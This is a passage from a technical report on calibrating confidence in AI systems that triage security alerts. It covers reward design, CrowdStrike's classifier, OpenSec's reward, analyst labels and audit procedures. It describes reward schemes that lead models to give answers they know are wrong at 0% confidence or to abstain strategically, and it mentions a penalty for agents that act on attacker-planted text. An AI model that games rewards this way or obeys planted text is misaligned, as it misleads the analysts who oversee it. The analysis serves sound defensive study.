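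Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score of the reported confidence from the usual reward:

R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and q is the confidence the model reports. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

E[R] = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so any other report lowers the expected reward. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.49 if it reports 70% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

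This reward is closely related to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) considers a system that answers whenever its confidence reaches the target t, and scores 1 − t if right and −t if wrong. Averaged over every target from 0 to 100%, that score is exactly half of Damani's reward.

The Brier term therefore weights all thresholds equally, although some matter more to a SOC than others. Suppose a SOC reviews every alert to which the system assigns more than a 2% probability of attack. If the system reports 0.1% when the true probability is 3%, the SOC wrongly closes the alert, but the expected Brier score rises by less than 0.001. Reporting 50% when the true probability is 60% raises it by 0.01, even though the SOC reviews the alert either way. The log score penalizes the first error more heavily,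 with an expected penalty of about 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the second.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

However, replacing the Brier term with a log term can backfire, and so can using either term alone. With the Brier term alone, the best expected reward for an answer is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so an unsure model does best by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets. Using the log score alone had the same effect.

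The weight of the term also matters. If the Brier term counts double, the best expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. The researchers tried this on a reading task in which some questions lacked the sources needed to answer them. The model learned to give up selectively, and got 53% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right, compared with 63% and 20% under the normal weight. With a log term of full weight, giving up has a higher expected reward than trying whenever p is below about 65%. At about a fifth of that weight, the model maintained its accuracy.

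This problem affects triage less than attribution. When triage has only two possible verdicts, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so a doubled Brier term never makes "unknown" the better answer. In attribution, the most likely of several suspected groups may have a probability of only 25%, and the same reward would then teach the system to answer "unknown".

A system that reports only a probability of attack avoids the problem, because its report cannot change whether the alert is an attack. Developers can then use the log score safely. If they have labels for the alerts, they don't need reinforcement learning either. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum without the noise of random sampling. Reinforcement learning is the right tool when developers can see only the outcome of the action the system took.

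### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed to answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model had to judge whether it had enough evidence. The table compares the result with ordinary training and with a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

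| | Correctness only | Correctness only, plus second model | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same task | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, same task | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other tasks | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, six other tasks | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Training with the combined reward reduced calibration error more than prompting did. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A SOC should expect a similar loss of calibration on alerts unlike those in training.

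Later studies disagree about whether the Brier term reduces accuracy. The derivation above shows that an ideal model loses no accuracy, but it doesn't cover how training reaches that ideal. Ma and colleagues found a noticeable drop in accuracy on hard mathematics. They argue that in an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, so the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict. Their alternative rewards the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence statement only for calibration, and its average accuracy was 4.3% higher than with Damani's reward. Tan and colleagues found that Damani's reward reduced accuracy little on most of their tasks, so the effect probably depends on the model and the problems.

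Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that training Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward lowered its calibration error but did not make its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the answers it produces, so it barely adjusts confidence values that the model almost never reports. The three models that Wang and colleagues examined reported a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of answers.

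One fix is to show the model examples of every confidence level before reinforcement learning begins. The model first answers each training question 50 times. If 20 answers are right, the success rate is 40%. Each answer's target confidence is the average of that rate and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong, so right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. This improved both calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement learning methods tested. A triage model that states a probability of attack could also have trouble with low probabilities, since it can hardly learn when to write "0.5%" if it never writes it.

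### Correction after training

Recalibrating a model's scores takes fewer resources than retraining it. The table compares three methods mentioned earlier, where s is the log-odds of the raw score.

| Method | Conversion | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divides s by a fitted number T | Makes every probability more or less extreme, but leaves 50% at 50% |
| Platt scaling | Replaces s with a·s + b | Also shifts every probability up or down |
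| Isotonic regression | Fits the best curve that never falls | Follows any rising shape, but needs more cases and can produce exactly 0% or 100% |

Platt scaling can also correct for the base rate. Setting a to 1 and b to −6.9 reproduces the earlier conversion of a 90% score to 0.9% for a base rate of one attack per thousand events.

None of these methods can separate two alerts that have the same score, so they are little help when a model gives nearly every verdict the same confidence. CrowdStrike ran into this problem when it trained a model to reason before giving a verdict.

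### CrowdStrike's classifier and its calibrator

The CrowdStrike study, *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, July 2026), uses Windows detections that human analysts at a large SOC had labeled malicious or benign. "Detections" is the company's term for alerts from its security software. The training set has 388,336 detections from eight weeks, the validation set 59,162 from the next two weeks, and the test set 42,686 from the week after that.

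Each detection describes the program that triggered it, the programs that launched that program, how common the file is and the suspected attack technique. In one example, the detection software flagged PowerPoint for "process injection", in which an intruder hides code inside another program. The model classified the detection as benign, noting that a standard Windows service had launched PowerPoint in the normal way.

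The researchers trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, in four stages. The accuracies below are for the validation data.

1. *Prompt optimization.* An automated search rewrote the model's instructions. When it maximized accuracy alone, it reached 87.5% with rigid rules, such as calling a detection benign whenever the file was common enough. The researchers considered these rules brittle and the resulting explanations useless to analysts. They added a score for the quality of the reasoning and settled for 72.0%.
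2. *Self-training.* The model learned from its own reasoning whenever it led to the analysts' label. When the model was wrong, the researchers gave a model the correct label and had it write an argument for that label. Accuracy rose to 81.7%.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The reward was 1 for a correct verdict in the right format and 0 otherwise. Accuracy rose to 87.7%.
4. *Confidence calibration.* A second copy of Nemotron learned to judge whether the first one's verdicts were right.

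The rigid rules had already reached 87.5%, almost the same as the fully trained classifier. They might have done worse on later data, but the study gives no test result for them, so it is unclear how much the later stages improved accuracy over the rules.

The fourth stage was necessary because reasoning had made the label's probability useless as a measure of confidence. The model typically wrote something like "the detection is malicious" just before its label, which made the label's probability close to 1 even when the argument was wrong.

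To train the calibrator, the researchers had the classifier judge each training detection four times and marked each verdict right or wrong. The calibrator then learned to answer "correct" or "incorrect" when given the detection and the classifier's reasoning and verdict. Its confidence that the verdict is right comes from the probabilities of those two words, as with "yes" and "no" in the earlier formula.

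SOC analysts told the researchers that they would let the system close detections at 98% precision and prioritize them at 99%. For each verdict, the researchers found the lowest confidence threshold that met the precision target on the validation data, then applied it to the test week. They compared the system with a version of Nemotron trained to give only a label, whose label probabilities could be used as confidence scores.

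| High-confidence setting | Label only, validation | Label only, test | Reasoning and calibrator, validation | Reasoning and calibrator, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign precision | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 90.8% |
| Benign recall | 7.2% | 21.8% | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Malicious precision | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Malicious recall | 23.8% | 34.7% | 46.5% | 53.0% |

In the test week, the system with the calibrator could close 64.8% of the benign detections, compared with 21.8% for the label-only model. An untrained copy of Nemotron, used as the calibrator, gave every verdict nearly the same confidence, about 73%, so no threshold could pick out a group of verdicts with 98% precision, and benign recall was zero.

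### The same thresholds on later data

The new system's benign precision fell from 98.0% to 90.8% in the test week, so about one closure in 11 was an attack, rather than the intended one in 50. If missing an attack is as bad as doing 50 reviews, the system would only break even at 98% precision, because every 50 closures would save 50 reviews and miss one attack. At the actual precision, it misses an attack for about every 11 reviews it saves.

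The one-in-11 figure depends on how common attacks are. Results for a sample of 1,000 test detections imply that about 61% were malicious, far more than in most queues. On that basis, the system would have closed roughly 1,100 malicious detections in the test week, about 4% of all detections. With the same error rates in a queue where 10% of alerts were attacks, about one closure in 140 would be an attack.

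The gain of 43 percentage points in benign recall is also not a like-for-like comparison, because the label-only model kept its precision at 98.3%. At its medium-confidence setting, that model had 75.6% recall and 89.2% precision in the test week, slightly better than the new system's 74.0% and 87.2% at its medium setting. Reasoning and a calibrator may therefore have no advantage for closing alerts if a SOC accepts about 90% precision. The improvement for malicious detections is more convincing because precision and recall were both higher.

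Khanna and colleagues link the drop in precision to the classifier's lower accuracy on the test data and conclude that their system is more sensitive to changes in the data. But the label-only model's precision at its medium setting fell almost as far, from 95.7% to 89.2%. The label-only model's strictest setting may have held up only because it closed so few detections. Whatever the cause, the thresholds became unsafe within weeks. The researchers recommend monitoring and periodic recalibration, which would require analysts to keep checking some of the detections the system closes.

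The researchers believe the calibrator benefits from reading the reasoning, but they did not test one that reads only the detection and the verdict. A persuasive argument for a wrong verdict could also mislead the calibrator. Some detections include notes from the company's own threat hunters, so the system's accuracy partly reflects their judgments.

### What OpenSec's reward teaches

An agent can also learn bad habits from the values a reward assigns to doubt and inaction. Barnes designed OpenSec, the simulated incidents described earlier, to train and test agents.

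| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Identifying a field in the report correctly | +1 |
| Answering "unknown" for a field | −0.5 |
| Correct containment action | +1 |
| Wrong containment action | −0.5, up to a cap |
| Acting on text planted by the attacker | −2 |
| Each step taken | −0.1 |
| Leaving the attacker uncontained | 0 |

Barnes does not say what a wrong answer for a field costs. If it costs w, a guess with a probability p of being right beats "unknown" when

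p > (w − 0.5) / (1 + w)

Suppose an agent earns one point for naming the right culprit, loses half a point for answering "unknown", and loses w points for naming the wrong culprit. If w is 0.5 or less, any guess that might be right scores better on average than "unknown". To teach the agent to name a culprit only when it is at least 90% sure, w would have to be 14. If "unknown" carried no penalty, as in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, a w of 9 would be enough.

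Leaving the attacker uncontained carries no penalty, but the agent misses the point it could have earned. With the deduction for each step included, acting on a target raises the expected score when the agent is more than 40% sure it is right. That threshold is not unreasonable for an action that does little harm if wrong. The cap on penalties for wrong actions is more harmful. Once an agent reaches it, further wrong actions lose only the step deduction, so acting raises the expected score whenever the agent is more than 10% sure.

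The penalty for each step also discourages checking. If one step would settle whether a machine is compromised, an agent that is already more than about 83% sure it is compromised gets a higher reward on average by isolating it without checking.

In Barnes's test of four models, Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a wrong action but the lowest average reward, 2.37. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest average reward, 3.45, although it took a wrong action in 65% of episodes. Barnes warns against using the total reward alone to decide whether to deploy a model. He presents a penalty for missed containment as a later stage of training. In a small trial, a model trained with the reward still took a wrong action in 70% of episodes.

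### Learning from analysts' corrections

Analysts' decisions are the most plentiful source of training labels in a SOC. *REFINE*, a system from Baidu, keeps its triage knowledge in written instructions, which a language model revises after comparing an agent's verdicts with analysts' decisions to close or escalate alerts. For each of four alert types, the researchers used 100 alerts for revision and 150 later ones for testing. They accepted only instructions that caught every escalated alert in the revision set.

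On the later alerts, the agent still caught every escalated alert in three of the four types. In the fourth, alerts about suspicious programs running on a machine, it missed about 12 of 60. It missed no escalated alerts about stolen credentials, but its accuracy on that type fell from 91% to 54%. Most of the harmless alerts in the later period came from programs that had not appeared earlier, and the agent escalated many of them, which creates extra work but does not hide attacks.

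The researchers state that their labels reflect one company's priorities and tolerance for risk, not universal truth. They treat disagreements among analysts as differences in standards, not as errors. This is reasonable for deciding what to escalate. Once a firewall blocks a known malicious address, for example, a SOC may stop escalating alerts about that address. But the traffic is still malicious, and a system trained to treat closed alerts as harmless will understate the probability of attack. A SOC that wants calibrated probabilities should record separately whether an alert was an attack and whether it was worth escalating.

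Even a perfect scoring rule rewards agreement with the labels, including the wrong ones. If analysts recognize a share d of attacks and mislabel a share f of harmless alerts as attacks, the system learns to report

p·d + (1 − p)·f

instead of p. With d at 80% and f at 1%, a true probability of 10% becomes 8.9% and one of 0.5% becomes 1.4%. With a 2% threshold for review, neither error changes the decision. The danger comes when mistakes cluster. If analysts always close one kind of attack, the system learns to call it harmless, and its probabilities will match the records perfectly. Self-training of the kind CrowdStrike used could make this worse by teaching the model to write convincing arguments for mistaken labels.

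Training can also reinforce a system's mistakes if the labels come from analysts who have seen its verdicts. In Microsoft's phishing trial, nearly half of the analysts accepted a wrong "not malicious" verdict. Training on their answers would have taught the agent that it was right. Labels from analysts who decide before seeing the verdict avoid this problem, but alerts that nobody examines still produce no labels.

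Corrections can also lean in one direction. In the university field study, nearly all of the analysts' changes made a verdict less alarming, so an assistant trained on them would have learned little except to raise fewer alarms. Before training on such corrections, a SOC could have a second analyst judge a random sample of those alerts without seeing the first analyst's answer.

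## Ground truth and the audit of stated confidence

An audit of a triage system compares the system's stated probabilities with what the alerts turned out to be. Ground truth, the best available record of whether each alert was an attack, is harder to obtain than the stated probabilities. It usually comes from the same busy analysts whose work the system is supposed to reduce.

### What can count as the truth about an alert

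The table ranks four kinds of label by how much trust they deserve for a single alert.

| Label | Reason to believe it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test attack | The tester ran the attack and knows which events belong to it | It covers only attacks that someone thought to run |
| Later confirmed compromise | Investigators traced an intruder back to the alert | It can take months, and it never shows that an alert was harmless |
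| Agreement between analysts | Two people who judge separately seldom make the same slip | Both may lack the same log |
| One analyst's label | Somebody looked | Haste, habit and differing definitions |

The order is nearly reversed for coverage. A SOC has an analyst's label for every alert someone examined, but probably only a few confirmed compromises a year.

Labels can also change. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) notes that reliable labels for network attacks are typically unavailable, and suggests waiting until the ground truth is stable. In a SOC, however, logs expire. If the SOC deletes network records after 30 days, an analyst who returns to a tunnel alert after 90 days has less evidence than the analyst who closed it had. An auditor should therefore save the logs for sampled alerts on the day of sampling and correct the labels later if necessary.

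Agreement between analysts needs an adjustment for luck. For *SIR-Bench*, one security engineer labeled each case and another reviewed it, and they agreed on 94.2% of verdicts. The usual adjusted measure is kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 60% of the cases were attacks, so two people guessing in that proportion would agree 52% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement), close to the published 0.87. The engineers may have agreed partly because the second reviewed the first one's answer.

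In a live queue, raw percentage agreement would be useless. If two analysts each marked a random 1% of alerts as attacks, they would agree on 98% of alerts but have a kappa of zero.

Sometimes an alert does not contain enough information for a correct label. In ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, three of the 225 attack alerts came from log lines that were identical to harmless ones except for the time and process number, so the two could be distinguished only by the surrounding events.

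### How missing labels hide misses

Selective labels are outcome labels that exist only for the cases someone chose to examine. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to look into the call. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar problems in medical testing, lending, policing and content moderation.

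A triage system that closes alerts determines which of its verdicts anyone will check. In the invented example below, the system escalates 1,000 alerts and closes 9,000. Analysts label every escalated alert correctly. Nobody opens the closed ones, and the SOC records them as benign unless someone later discovers an intrusion.

| | Alerts | Stated probability | Attacks on record | Recorded rate | Actual attacks | Actual rate |
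|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 20% | 200 | 20% |
| Closed | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 0.1% | 45 | 0.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | | 209 | 2.1% | 245 | 2.5% |

Only 9 of the 45 attacks that the system closed were ever discovered. The recorded attack rate among closures matches the stated probability exactly, so the system looks perfectly calibrated, although the true rate was five times as high. In the record, it also appears to have caught 96% of attacks (200 of 209), but it actually caught 82% (200 of 245).

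Leaving unexamined alerts out of the calculation is no better. Only the escalated alerts would remain, and they provide no information about the near-zero probabilities the system uses to close alerts.

An actual rate of 0.5% may still be low enough to justify closing most of these alerts. But if the 36 unrecorded attacks all came from one detection rule that produced 600 of the closed alerts, the probability of attack for that rule was at least 6%. That is well above a 2% threshold for review, but a reviewer could not tell this from the records.

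Statisticians have methods for filling in missing labels, but these depend on assumptions about why people examined some cases and not others. In simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency* could check its method against the true outcome of every case. A SOC doesn't know the true outcome of every alert, and the nearest substitute is to reopen a random sample of closed ones. Once it starts, its recorded misses will probably rise even if the system has not got worse.

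### What the available data can test

Several public or published collections offer labeled alerts, with very different kinds of truth behind them.

| Data | Size | Source of the labels | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 1 million incidents with 1.6 million alerts, from 6,100 organizations over two weeks | Customers' own analysts | Incidents that nobody graded, exact times |
| SIR-Bench | 794 cases built from 129 incident patterns | The actions that researchers replayed, with review by engineers | Activity inside machines |
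| SIABench | 135 alerts, 55 of them real attacks, and 25 investigations with 229 questions | For alerts, matches with labeled network traffic | Users, machines and their history |
| ALERT-BENCH | 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related, over four days | Matches with a record of the attacker's steps | Attacks other than web reconnaissance |

Freitas, Gharib and colleagues released the GUIDE dataset with their description of Microsoft's classifier. GUIDE is the only one of the four datasets drawn directly from real queues. The region it covers produced about 4.7 million incidents in two weeks, and GUIDE holds roughly a fifth of that number. The researchers acknowledge that customers' analysts do not grade all types of incidents, which biases the training data. A model trained on GUIDE therefore learns those analysts' judgments on the incidents they chose to grade.

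GUIDE is also poorly suited to testing whether calibration holds over time. Its training-test split balances grades, organizations and detectors but is not chronological, and Microsoft added noise to the timestamps to protect privacy. One field holds the "final verdict of threat analysis", which may give a model the answer. An auditor would need to establish whether that verdict existed when the analyst made the decision.

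*SIR-Bench* has firmer labels, because engineers at Amazon Web Services ran the attacks in test cloud accounts. Their agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, or 2.9%. The 95% interval would be 1.8% to 4.9% if the cases were independent, but a language model wrote most of them as variations on 129 patterns, so the real uncertainty is larger. The agent's tools relied on CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions in an account, which does not record the programs running on a machine.

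The share of closed cases that are attacks also depends on the base rate. The agent closed 248 cases, and 14 of them (5.6%) were attacks. With the same error rates in a queue where 1% of alerts were attacks, about one closure in 2,500 would be an attack.

Jajodia and colleagues built SIABench's alerts by running two intrusion detectors over recorded traffic. They counted an alert as real if its addresses, ports and time matched traffic labeled malicious, even if the rule had fired for the wrong reason. One of their two sources has only five real attacks. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each recognized four, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 28% to 99%. The traffic recordings are public, so the models may have trained on them.

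ALERT-BENCH counts an alert as benign if it matches no recorded attack step, so alerts caused by an unrecorded step are mislabeled as benign. The researchers chose the scenario with the fewest alerts from the eight recorded, which made it affordable to run many agents.

These collections can reveal a bad system before anyone buys it, but only an audit of a SOC's own alerts can establish whether a stated probability of 0.1% is accurate there.

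### Scoring attribution without a known culprit

An auditor can reopen a closed alert and look for signs of an attack, but can seldom find out who was behind it. Official confirmation of the attacker's identity may come years later, and mostly for large attacks. A SOC that scores its assistant's attributions against published threat reports should describe the result as agreement with those reports rather than accuracy, because the reports can be wrong or copy one another.

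Some of the smaller claims that support an attribution can be checked later. If an assistant gives a 30% probability that payroll data left the network, recovered firewall records may settle the question within days. If it gives a 60% probability that two intrusions belong to the same cluster, analysts can reassess that claim once the malware analysis is complete. These smaller claims are common enough to test the assistant's calibration.

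A red team, hired to attack its own client, can also test the assistant by planting an attack that copies the tools of group G. Because G was not responsible, any probability the assistant gives to G measures how easily a false flag misleads it.

The level of detail in the score matters as well. Li, who showed that a system can meet a risk limit by rarely acting, also proves that counting vaguer answers as correct lowers its reported error without making it any better at the task. Suppose an assistant's best guess at the responsible group is wrong in 40 of 100 intrusions. It withholds 15 of those wrong guesses. In another 18 it names the wrong group but the right sponsor. If the auditor scores only the sponsor, seven errors remain:

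40 wrong guesses = 7 reported errors + 15 withheld + 18 hidden by the broader label

An attribution score should therefore state whether it covers clusters, groups or sponsors, and how often the assistant gave no answer.

Attack techniques are easier to check than culprits, but Li's technique labels were still converted from the datasets' broad attack categories, so they were not independent judgments about each alert.

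### An audit step by step

The procedure below combines the safeguards discussed so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole in a SOC, but each step addresses a known source of error.

1. Record every probability before anyone knows the outcome. Store it with the time, the model version, the threshold and the evidence retrieved, in a log that nobody can edit afterward. The agents in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* used a ledger of this kind, which allowed new entries but no changes to old ones.
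2. Split the data by time. Fit the calibration and thresholds on earlier alerts, then audit later ones. A random split can put alerts from one intrusion on both sides, and it would have concealed a decline like the one in CrowdStrike's later test week.
3. Sample closed alerts at random within bands of stated probability. If analysts choose the alerts themselves, they will tend to pick the suspicious ones. Save the relevant logs immediately.
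4. Hide the system's verdict, probability and report from the reviewers. Mix in some escalated alerts and planted attacks, so that the reviewers cannot infer that the system closed everything they see.
5. Have two reviewers judge each alert separately, with more time than a tier 1 analyst gets and with any evidence that has since arrived. A third person settles disagreements. Count alerts that nobody can resolve separately, because calling them benign would bring back the original problem.
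6. Reweight the results. If reviewers opened one in 50 alerts from a band, each attack they found there stands for about 50.
7. Report the results by alert type and probability band, with the counts and a 95% interval for each rate.

Elastic, a security software company, uses two of these safeguards to compare language models. It records every tool a model calls and what the tool returns, so a judge can tell whether a claimed lookup took place. It also removes the models' names before judging, which prevents favoritism toward a vendor, but the judges still read each model's answer. A triage audit has to hide the answer from judges too, because seeing a wrong all-clear led many analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial to miss an attack.

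Here is an invented month in which a system closed 81,000 alerts and reviewers opened 3,000 of them.

| Stated probability | Average stated | Closed | Reviewed | Attacks found | Rate (95% interval) | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0.02% | 70,000 | 1,400 | 0 | 0% (0–0.27%) | 0 |
| 0.1–0.5% | 0.2% | 9,000 | 900 | 3 | 0.33% (0.11–0.97%) | 30 |
| 0.5–2% | 1% | 2,000 | 700 | 14 | 2% (1.2–3.3%) | 40 |
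| Total | | 81,000 | 3,000 | 17 | | 70 |

After reweighting, an estimated 70 of 81,000 closures, or 0.09%, were attacks. The unweighted rate of 0.57% (17 attacks in 3,000 reviews) is higher because the reviewers deliberately opened more of the doubtful alerts.

The system understated the risk in the top band, because the whole interval lies above the stated average of 1%. In the middle band, the result is compatible with the stated 0.2%. The lowest band looks perfect, but its number of attacks is the least certain. A rate of 0.27% among its 70,000 alerts would mean about 190 attacks, more than the estimate for all three bands together. The next audit should put more of its reviews in that band.

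The audit also has to report the share of attacks that the system missed. If analysts confirmed 280 attacks among the escalated alerts, the system closed about 70 of 350 attacks, or one in five. A manager told only that 0.09% of closures were attacks might not realize this.

The intervals assume that the alerts are independent. If the 14 attacks in the top band were all steps in one intrusion, they would be closer to one observation than to 14. Canale avoids this problem by counting attack cases separately from alerts. A SOC can avoid it by sampling one alert per incident or by reporting both counts.

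### How many closures to review

Suppose reviewers open n randomly chosen closures and find no attacks. If a share m of all closures are attacks, the chance of finding none is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

The true rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. It takes about 300 clean reviews to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The earlier figure of 2,302 for the 0.1% limit was lower because that method allowed a 10% chance of error. The intervals in the table are slightly wider than 3/n because they also allow for error in the other direction.

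A good system can easily fail this test. If only 0.02% of closures are attacks, a fifth of the allowed rate, 3,000 reviews still have a 45% chance of including at least one. With one miss, the upper limit is about 4.7/n, so the SOC would have needed about 4,700 reviews. Sampling until the result looks good would give a bad system repeated chances to pass, so it is better to fix a larger sample in advance and allow a few misses. With 6,300 reviews and up to two misses allowed, the upper limit is still 0.1%, and the good system passes 87% of the time.

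Reviewers miss attacks too. If they recognize only 80% of the attacks in the sample, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), so showing a limit of 0.1% takes 3,750 reviews with no misses found, instead of 3,000. Reviewers also mistake harmless alerts for attacks. If they do this with one harmless alert in 200, 3,000 reviews will produce about 15 false misses, compared with three real ones at a true miss rate of 0.1%. Every apparent miss therefore needs full investigation before it is counted.

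With one reviewer per alert and ten minutes per review, 3,000 reviews take 500 hours, or about 11 working days for a team of seven that does nothing else. Doing twelve reviews each working day would spread the work over a year, but the model and the attacks would change during that time, so the result would be an average over the year. Checking ten alert types to the same standard would take ten times as many reviews. Most SOCs will have to settle for a limit of 1% on individual types, or concentrate on the types where a miss would do the most damage.

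Some SOCs are already familiar with routine sampling. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe how Expel, which monitors other organizations' networks, checks its analysts' work. On a typical day, its analysts handle about 500 alerts, 30 investigations and two or three incidents. Expel applies acceptance sampling to each group, a method from manufacturing in which inspectors check part of a batch to decide whether the whole batch is good enough.

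Small daily samples are good for finding common faults. If 0.5% of closures are attacks and reviewers open 20 closures a day, they have about a 10% chance of seeing an attack that day. The SOC can learn about rare misses only by pooling months of reviews.

### How planted attacks help and mislead

Attacks are rare, so random sampling finds few of them. Planting 50 attacks gives a quick estimate of the share that the system catches. It also tests the logs and detection rules that come before the system, which a sample of closed alerts can't do because it never includes attacks that produced no alert. Planted cases can also measure the reviewers. If they recognize 40 of 50, their detection rate is 80%, with an interval of 67% to 89%.

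The main weakness is that the tester chooses the attacks. Canale's complete system found 61% of attacks in three simulated test periods and 57% in three new ones, but only 17% when the attacks were of types held out from tuning. All the attacks were artificial and had exact labels, yet the detection rate depended mostly on whether the developer had tuned the system for that attack type. A SOC should have someone other than the system's developers choose the attacks, and keep some types secret until the audit.

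Planted attacks may also be recognizable for reasons that don't apply to real ones. Elastic's test intrusion uses the digital fingerprint of EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus products flag by design, which keeps the correct answer stable. In one recorded run, 65 antivirus engines flagged the file. New malware may trigger few of them, so a model that relies on antivirus results will look better in this test than it should.

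Canale checked the simulation for such shortcuts by testing how well different kinds of information separated planted events from normal ones. Identifiers gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The format of the records gave 0.61 and their timing 0.63, so both leaked a little. The content gave 0.72, as expected if attacks really look different from normal activity. A SOC can run the same check on its own planted alerts. If a simple model can pick them out from the account name or the time of day, the test isn't measuring how well the assistant recognizes attacks.

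In a related experiment by Canale, a malware detector that reads raw files wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar software tools, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools it had not seen. The detector had partly learned a shortcut, recognizing the tools instead of the malware.

Simulated background activity can also be too uniform. The simulated employees varied far less in how active they were than people in the reference data. On 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a red team's activity, Canale's detection methods detected the red team only once within the limit of ten false alarms a day. That test was also harder because the records came from a single type of log.

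Planted attacks also cannot show how common real attacks are. A SOC that adds 50 attacks to 10,000 alerts has changed the base rate, and must remove them before checking whether about 0.1% of the alerts given a 0.1% chance of being an attack are real attacks. The SOC can use planted attacks to estimate the share of known kinds of attack that the system catches, and random reviews of closed alerts to estimate how many attacks remain among them.

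### When to recalibrate and when to stop closing alerts

The SOC should compare the number of missed attacks with the number that the probabilities predict, because a single miss does not prove bad calibration. In the invented month above, the system closed 70,000 alerts at an average attack probability of 0.02%. Even if those probabilities were exactly right, the SOC should expect about 14 attacks among the closed alerts.

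Misses that come to light on their own can show that the probabilities are too low, but they can't confirm that the probabilities are accurate. If 30 attacks from that band surface in a month, the probabilities are almost certainly too low, because the actual number is at least 30. If only two surface, the SOC has learned very little, because others may remain undetected.

The SOC should write down its triggers before the audit, when nobody yet has a result to defend. The table lists proposed triggers based on the calculations above.

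| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The interval for a band excludes the stated average but stays below the review threshold | Recalibrate |
| The interval includes the review threshold | Send that band to analysts while reviewing a larger sample |
| The whole interval for an alert type is above the threshold | Stop closing that type |
| The system closes a planted attack with near certainty | Stop closing similar alerts until reviewers have sampled them |
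| A log that the verdicts depend on stops arriving | Stop closing the alerts that need it |
| The vendor changes the model | Rerun a fixed set of labeled alerts before the new version closes anything |
| Random reviews of closures stop | Withdraw automatic closing altogether |

In the example, the top band falls under the second row because its interval of 1.2% to 3.3% includes a threshold of 2%. Sending that band to analysts would add 2,000 reviews a month, or about 11 hours of work a day at ten minutes per review.

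Stopping automatic closing for one alert type at a time keeps the extra work manageable. If the system closes 200 alerts of one type each day, reviewing them by hand takes about 33 hours a day, or five analysts. Reviewing all 81,000 monthly closures by hand would take about 450 hours a day, which few SOCs could staff, so the alerts would go unread. A SOC that might have to stop automatic closing completely should decide beforehand which alerts its analysts would read first.

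Recalibration needs new labels, and the audit supplies them. The SOC should then check the corrected system on a later sample.

### What NIST guidance asks for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known American guidance on handling security incidents, currently *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). It separates recommendations, which organizations should follow, from considerations, which they should think about following, and offers both as a starting point for organizations to adapt.

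According to NIST, most incident response policies include performance measures. A SOC could add the share of its closed alerts that were actually attacks. NIST also recommends that organizations document all incident response roles and give people the authority they need, so a policy should name who may let a model close alerts and who may stop it. If an outside provider does the work, the contract should define the provider's responsibilities, which could include keeping records of stated probabilities and announcing model changes.

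NIST also recommends that decisions about incidents consider other risks, including AI. It advises using lessons learned to make improvements without waiting for an incident to end. Its risk management advice comes closest to calibration in a note that a standard method of calculating risk helps in comparing the estimated and actual impacts of incidents. That comparison concerns damage, but the same records could also include the probability of attack and the eventual verdict.

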